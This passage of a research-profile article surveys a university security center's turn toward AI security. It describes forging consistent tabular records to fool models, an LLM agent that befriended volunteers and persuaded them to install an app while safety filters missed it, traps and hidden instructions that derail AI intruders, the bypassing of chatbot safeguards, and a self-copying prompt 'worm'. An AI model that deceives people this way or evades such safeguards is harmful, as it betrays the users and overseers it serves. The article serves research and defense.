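Puzis worked his way up at the Telekom lab from research assistant to team leader to project manager, a post he held until 2011, and became a lecturer at the university in 2012. Puzis (2024) dates his first job at the lab to 2005, a year before it opened, presumably because he counts the contract that preceded the lab. His doctorate was about where to place intrusion detectors in a network. Inspecting traffic everywhere is impractical, so the aim is to find the few points through which most of it passes. The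 same mathematics applies to friendships and to biology, and his work now extends to cyberbiosecurity, the protection of biological research and production from cyberattack. According to Postdoc Israel's *Prof. Rami Puzis*, his group has recently applied psychological measurement to language models.

Shapira studied musicology and computer science and worked as a programmer before she came to Beersheba in 1995. She told Ben-Gurion University that she was its first doctoral student in information systems engineering. She chaired the department from 2011 to 2017. Her main subject is recommender systems, on which she and Rokach edited a standard handbook. These systems must build a profile of a person's habits, which is also useful in security because a change in habits can reveal an impostor. In 2017, she, Rokach, Mirsky and Liron Ben Kimon published a way to verify a phone's user from sequences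 of touch gestures.

Oren joined after a doctorate at Tel Aviv University, research at Columbia University and a job in Samsung's security laboratory. He studies side-channel attacks, which exploit the physical traces of a computation, such as the time it takes or the electricity it uses. A mathematically sound cipher can still leak its key through the power supply of the chip that runs it. One of his 2023 papers, listed in the online bibliography *Yossef Oren*, is about recognizing individual PCs by their power consumption.

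## How far has the center moved to AI security?

AI plays three parts in security research. Defenders use it to protect computers and networks, as Shabtai and his colleagues did when they trained models to spot hijacked cameras. AI security is the protection of AI systems themselves from people who want to fool, steal or misuse them. Offensive AI is the use of AI by attackers, for example to write phishing emails or clone a voice. The center has used machine learning for defense for most of its history, so another paper on a malware detector does not indicate a move to AI security.

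Researchers do not always use the terms this way. In *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023) also count attacks on AI as offensive AI. Under that definition, copying a bank's fraud-detection model and using AI to impersonate its chairman are both offensive AI, although the defenses against them have little in common.

The center had funding for AI security in 2018 and published on offensive AI in 2019. Work on both subjects has grown since, mainly in Shabtai's and Mirsky's groups, and the older work on malware, devices and aircraft has continued.

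### From detectors to attacks on detectors

In 2018, Mirsky, Elovici, Shabtai and a colleague published Kitsune, software that monitors a network for intrusions. It uses a set of autoencoders, a kind of neural network that the group also trained on traffic from connected devices. Mirsky and colleagues later cited Kitsune as an example of defenders using AI.

A detector like this is also a new target for attackers, who can shape their traffic until it looks normal or slip bad examples into the data the detector learns from. People who build detectors run into these problems early, which is probably how the center came to work on AI security.

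The Royal Bank of Canada began funding AI security research at the CSRC in 2018, with $2 million for work on "adversarial artificial intelligence" (NoCamels, June 27, 2018). The project aimed to test how well AI models withstand tampering and to make them more resilient. Elovici and Shabtai were to do the research, according to Finextra's *RBC to spend 2 million on research into AI based cybersecurity*. Mondaq's *Royal Bank of Canada invests $2 million in cybersecurity partnership* listed the uses as face and speech recognition and the detection of fraud and malware.

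A bank has an interest in AI security because it uses a fraud model to decide which payments to stop, and a criminal who learns what gets past the model can take money at once. The agreement is the earliest firm evidence that a sponsor paid the center for AI security. But the joint announcement also mentioned using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks, so some of the $2 million probably went to that older kind of work.

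At the USENIX Security conference in 2019, Mirsky, Elovici and two colleagues presented CT-GAN, a way to tamper with three-dimensional medical scans, which the Offensive AI Research Lab lists among its publications. GAN stands for generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces images and the other scores how realistic they are, which helps the first produce better fakes. In this attack, AI is the attacker's tool and the victim is a patient or a hospital. Mirsky and his colleagues went on to publish a detector for faked scans in 2025 and a study of the security of deep-learning defenses in medical imaging in 2026. His project on offensive AI thus led him to AI security.

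The center's AI security work also includes a 2020 study by Mirsky, Elovici, Ben Nassi and others of driver-assistance systems in cars, which an attacker can fool with a false image that appears for a split second.

### Which attacks did experts fear?

The group tried to rank the dangers in a survey by Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues. The first version came out in July 2021 and a revised one in January 2023, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025). Five academic teams worked through MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of the steps in a cyberattack, and searched the literature for ways AI could help at each step. They found 32 such capabilities, according to the abstract on Ben-Gurion University's *יובל אלוביץ* (Elovici's Hebrew page), or 33 according to an earlier manuscript. Then 22 experts, half from universities and half from companies and government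 agencies, answered 204 questions.

The experts rated each capability from 1 to 7 on four points: how much an attacker gains by using AI instead of older methods (profit, P), how easy the AI is to build and use (achievability, A), how easily a defender can detect or stop it (defeatability, D), and how much damage it does (harm, H). After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, Mirsky and colleagues calculated a threat score:

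T = H × ½(P + A) / D

If voice cloning scored 0.8 for both profit and achievability, 0.7 for harm and 0.5 for defeatability, its threat score would be 0.7 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.12. Mirsky and colleagues treated anything above 1 as a significant threat. If better detectors raised defeatability to 0.6, the score would drop to 0.93, below that threshold.

About 23 capabilities passed this test. The top three were impersonation, spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one person) and the theft of AI models. Only model theft is an attack on AI, as the other two use AI against people. Panelists from industry and academia disagreed about much of the rest. Those from industry worried most about attackers reverse engineering their software. The academics ranked spoofing of fingerprint and face recognition first, but it was not in industry's top ten.

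With only 22 participants, Mirsky and colleagues estimated a margin of error of about 20%. That estimate assumes a random sample, but some participants came from Georgia Tech, where Wenke Lee, a co-author of the survey, ran the group in which Mirsky had worked. The cutoff of 1 is also a convention, because opinions on a seven-point scale have no natural unit. The top three are more believable than the order below them because they scored well above the others.

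The experts were less worried about attackers fooling intrusion detectors, because an attacker cannot easily practice inside the victim's network. This is a mild argument against part of the center's research, but not against the work on fraud or face recognition, where an outsider may be able to make repeated attempts.

Mirsky and colleagues also concluded that AI was not yet mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision, and they did not expect this to change soon. By 2025, Mirsky's laboratory was building defenses against AI agents that could attack without supervision.

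### Forging a record that adds up

Much of the research on fooling AI models uses photographs. An attacker changes some pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model misreads the picture. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni, Elovici and Shabtai, 2024) instead studies tables, the form in which banks and hospitals keep most of their records. The paper appeared in the journal *Applied Soft Computing* in January 2026.

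A small change to a table can be easy to spot because it may contradict other fields. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 of it toward debts, but approves the loan when the applicant claims to earn $5,000. If the record also lists debt payments as a share of income, that field must fall from 25% to 20% to match. A successful forger has to change every field that depends on the false one.

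This is easy when the formula is public, as with body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight. It is harder for some fields in intensive care records because they depend partly on measurements missing from the data. For those fields, Itzhakev and colleagues trained regression models on genuine records to predict a value that fits the rest of the record. The method works only if the attacker knows which fields depend on others, and it cannot yet handle circular dependencies between fields.

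They tried seven attacks on four kinds of model. The data covered 83,978 intensive care patients, 4,971 Twitter users (some of them hateful), and 54,825 video streams from RADCOM, a company that serves telecom operators. Two of the attacks query the target model repeatedly and adjust the record after each answer. The other five train a substitute model, use it to work out the forgery, and query the real model only once.

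The attacks with repeated queries succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on the Twitter and hospital data. But they needed between a few hundred and about 120,000 queries per forged record, and on the Twitter data they changed around 103 of the 115 fields. The substitute-model attacks changed about seven. When they targeted the most influential fields, they succeeded in 20% to 86% of cases on the Twitter data and 16% to 49% on the hospital data. A bank, for example, would surely notice 120,000 applications from one person, so the less successful attacks may be the more dangerous ones. However, Itzhakev and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute data set with the same fields and as many records as the one used to train the real model. An insider or a competitor might have such data, but few others would.

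They also proposed a way to detect forgeries. Ordinary anomaly detection compares a record with all genuine records. Their method compares it only with genuine records that received the same decision, because a doctored loan application may look normal among all applications but odd among the approved ones. One version checks which fields drove the model's decision. In the best case, on the video data, it caught 88% of the forgeries from one attack, while the ordinary comparison caught none. It did better than the ordinary comparison on most of the data, but it usually caught fewer than 10% of forgeries on the hospital data and did worse than the ordinary comparison in a few cases elsewhere.

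### Scams and break-ins run by AI

Unlike Shabtai's group, which starts from models that attackers want to fool, Mirsky's laboratory often studies models that are used to deceive. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examined romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends a stranger by text message for weeks and then steers them to a fake investment site. The center shares credit for the study, since Gressel is at Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university in India, while Mirsky and one other author are in Beersheba.

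The team interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, many of them survivors of human trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the kind of scripted texting that an LLM could take over. From late 2024, the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to full automation was that forced labor was still cheaper than paying for the models.

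Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the job by having 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an LLM agent. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations friendly rather than romantic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

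A gap of six people is small, and it has other possible explanations. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and a scammer with months of practice might do better. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle game. And installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The better-supported result is that an AI kept up a week-long friendship with people who mostly did not suspect it was an AI. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so newer models could probably do this better, unless their developers have made them harder to misuse.

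Three popular safety filters flagged none of the scam conversations. A message asking how somebody's day went is harmless by itself, so a filter that checks single messages for harmful content will not catch the harmful purpose of the whole conversation.

In the same year, the laboratory published a defense against AI agents that break into networks. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes how to exploit the weaknesses of LLMs, such as their biases and limited memory. A defender can hide a valuable machine behind misleading information, plant honeytokens (decoy data that no honest user would touch) or lead the agent into a loop that wastes its effort. The team offered 15 techniques and protected all 11 of its test machines, which came from capture-the-flag hacking exercises. It also released software that adds such traps to a network automatically.

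A perfect score on 11 practice machines is encouraging, but real networks are larger and messier. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* is one of several recent proposals to deceive AI intruders. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies of such deception include a control with the same ordinary protections but no traps. Without that comparison, a defender cannot tell how much protection the traps add.

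Attackers' agents can also recognize and avoid decoys, a problem *Say Shibboleth* (2026) raises about related systems. Some of those systems depend on hidden instructions that newer models increasingly resist. Most of the Beersheba techniques do not use hidden instructions, so they may last longer, but an agent could still learn to avoid their decoys. One Beersheba technique tricks the agent into running code that may give the defender access to the attacker's computers. *Say Shibboleth* considers similar methods unsuitable for general use because they can amount to hacking back. A company that tried this might break into another victim's computer, since attackers often work through hijacked machines.

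### Chatbots without working safeguards

In May 2025, Rokach, Michael Fire, who is probably not a member of the center, and colleagues published *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis et al., 2025), a warning about AI models with weak or missing safeguards. They found that nearly all the chatbots they tested could give harmful answers despite their safeguards. They recommended that developers keep dangerous material out of the training data, filter both questions and answers, keep testing their own models for flaws, and use machine unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a finished model. They also argued that governments should treat models without safeguards as a serious security risk, comparable to unlicensed weapons.

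Fire and colleagues reported the problem to several leading developers. Some did not reply, and others said it fell outside their bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting flaws. The paper gives only the researchers' account of these exchanges.

*Dark LLMs* is a short position paper that offers little evidence. It has no table of results, so a reader cannot see which models failed, how often, or on what questions. Its general warning is plausible, but it cannot show whether one developer's safeguards are better than another's. Most of its recommendations suit companies that run their models on their own servers. Fire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Later filters or unlearning would not reach those copies. For open models, the choice of training data matters most, because developers make it before release.

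The center cannot take credit for the "AI worm", a prompt that copies itself between AI email assistants. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) lists only the Technion and the software company Intuit as affiliations, although Nassi had earlier published with Elovici.

### Mirsky's European grant

The European Research Council has awarded Mirsky €1.5 million over five years to study the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Ben-Gurion University's *Dr. Yisroel Mirsky awarded prestigious ERC grant to safeguard future AI systems*, he described AGI as AI with human-level abilities to learn, reason and adapt across many fields. He wants to anticipate the risks of such systems and find ways to prevent unintended harm.

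This question differs from those the center usually studies. Security research normally begins with an attacker who wants to steal a file or stop a machine, and the defender knows how the system should behave. An AGI could do harm without any attacker, for instance by pursuing a goal in a way its makers did not intend. Researchers may also have to design protection for a system that does not exist yet, which makes the protection hard to test.

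Some habits from security should still be useful, especially the assumption that something clever will look for a way around every control. Mirsky contrasted AGI with today's AI, which he said performs narrow tasks such as generating text. His laboratory's work on automated intruders weakens that contrast, because those agents already take many steps toward a goal on their own. The grant also comes from a body that doesn't buy or sell security products, which is unusual at the center.

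### Has the rest of the center changed?

Mirsky's publications show a clear change since his doctorate on connected devices. His Ben-Gurion University research profile lists ten papers from 2024 to 2026. Judging by their titles, five are about attacks on AI models or the models' reliability, four are about attackers' use of AI, and one is about protecting biometric systems after a data breach. None is about connected devices. But Mirsky founded his laboratory to study offensive AI, so his papers are weak evidence of what the other seven researchers on the center's staff page study.

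The whole group's move to AI security is harder to measure. Ben-Gurion University says that the S³ institute, to which the center belongs, has "a strong focus on developing new approaches to securing AI systems". The institute's page on the research portal shows only three papers from 2026. One is the study of forged records, and the other two apply AI to venture capital and to disaster assessment. Three papers are too few for a count by topic, and some of the institute's members do not work on security.

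There is good evidence that the older work continues. Two of the three laboratories listed on the center's website in May 2026 were for malware and connected devices, and Nissim was still publishing on malware in 2024. Boeing's contract, the largest recent one, is for aviation and is worth about five times what the Royal Bank of Canada paid. Aviation isn't new to the center, since Elovici contributed in 2019 to a data set on spoofing attacks against MIL-STD-1553, a communication standard in military aircraft.

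The center has added AI security and offensive AI to its older subjects, which it still studies. The old and new subjects are also getting harder to separate, because the sponsors' products increasingly contain AI. The Telekom lab has worked on phone networks since 2006, and its 2025 paper covered attacks on the machine learning inside them. Boeing's contract covers autonomous aircraft, and protecting those may well mean protecting the AI that flies them.
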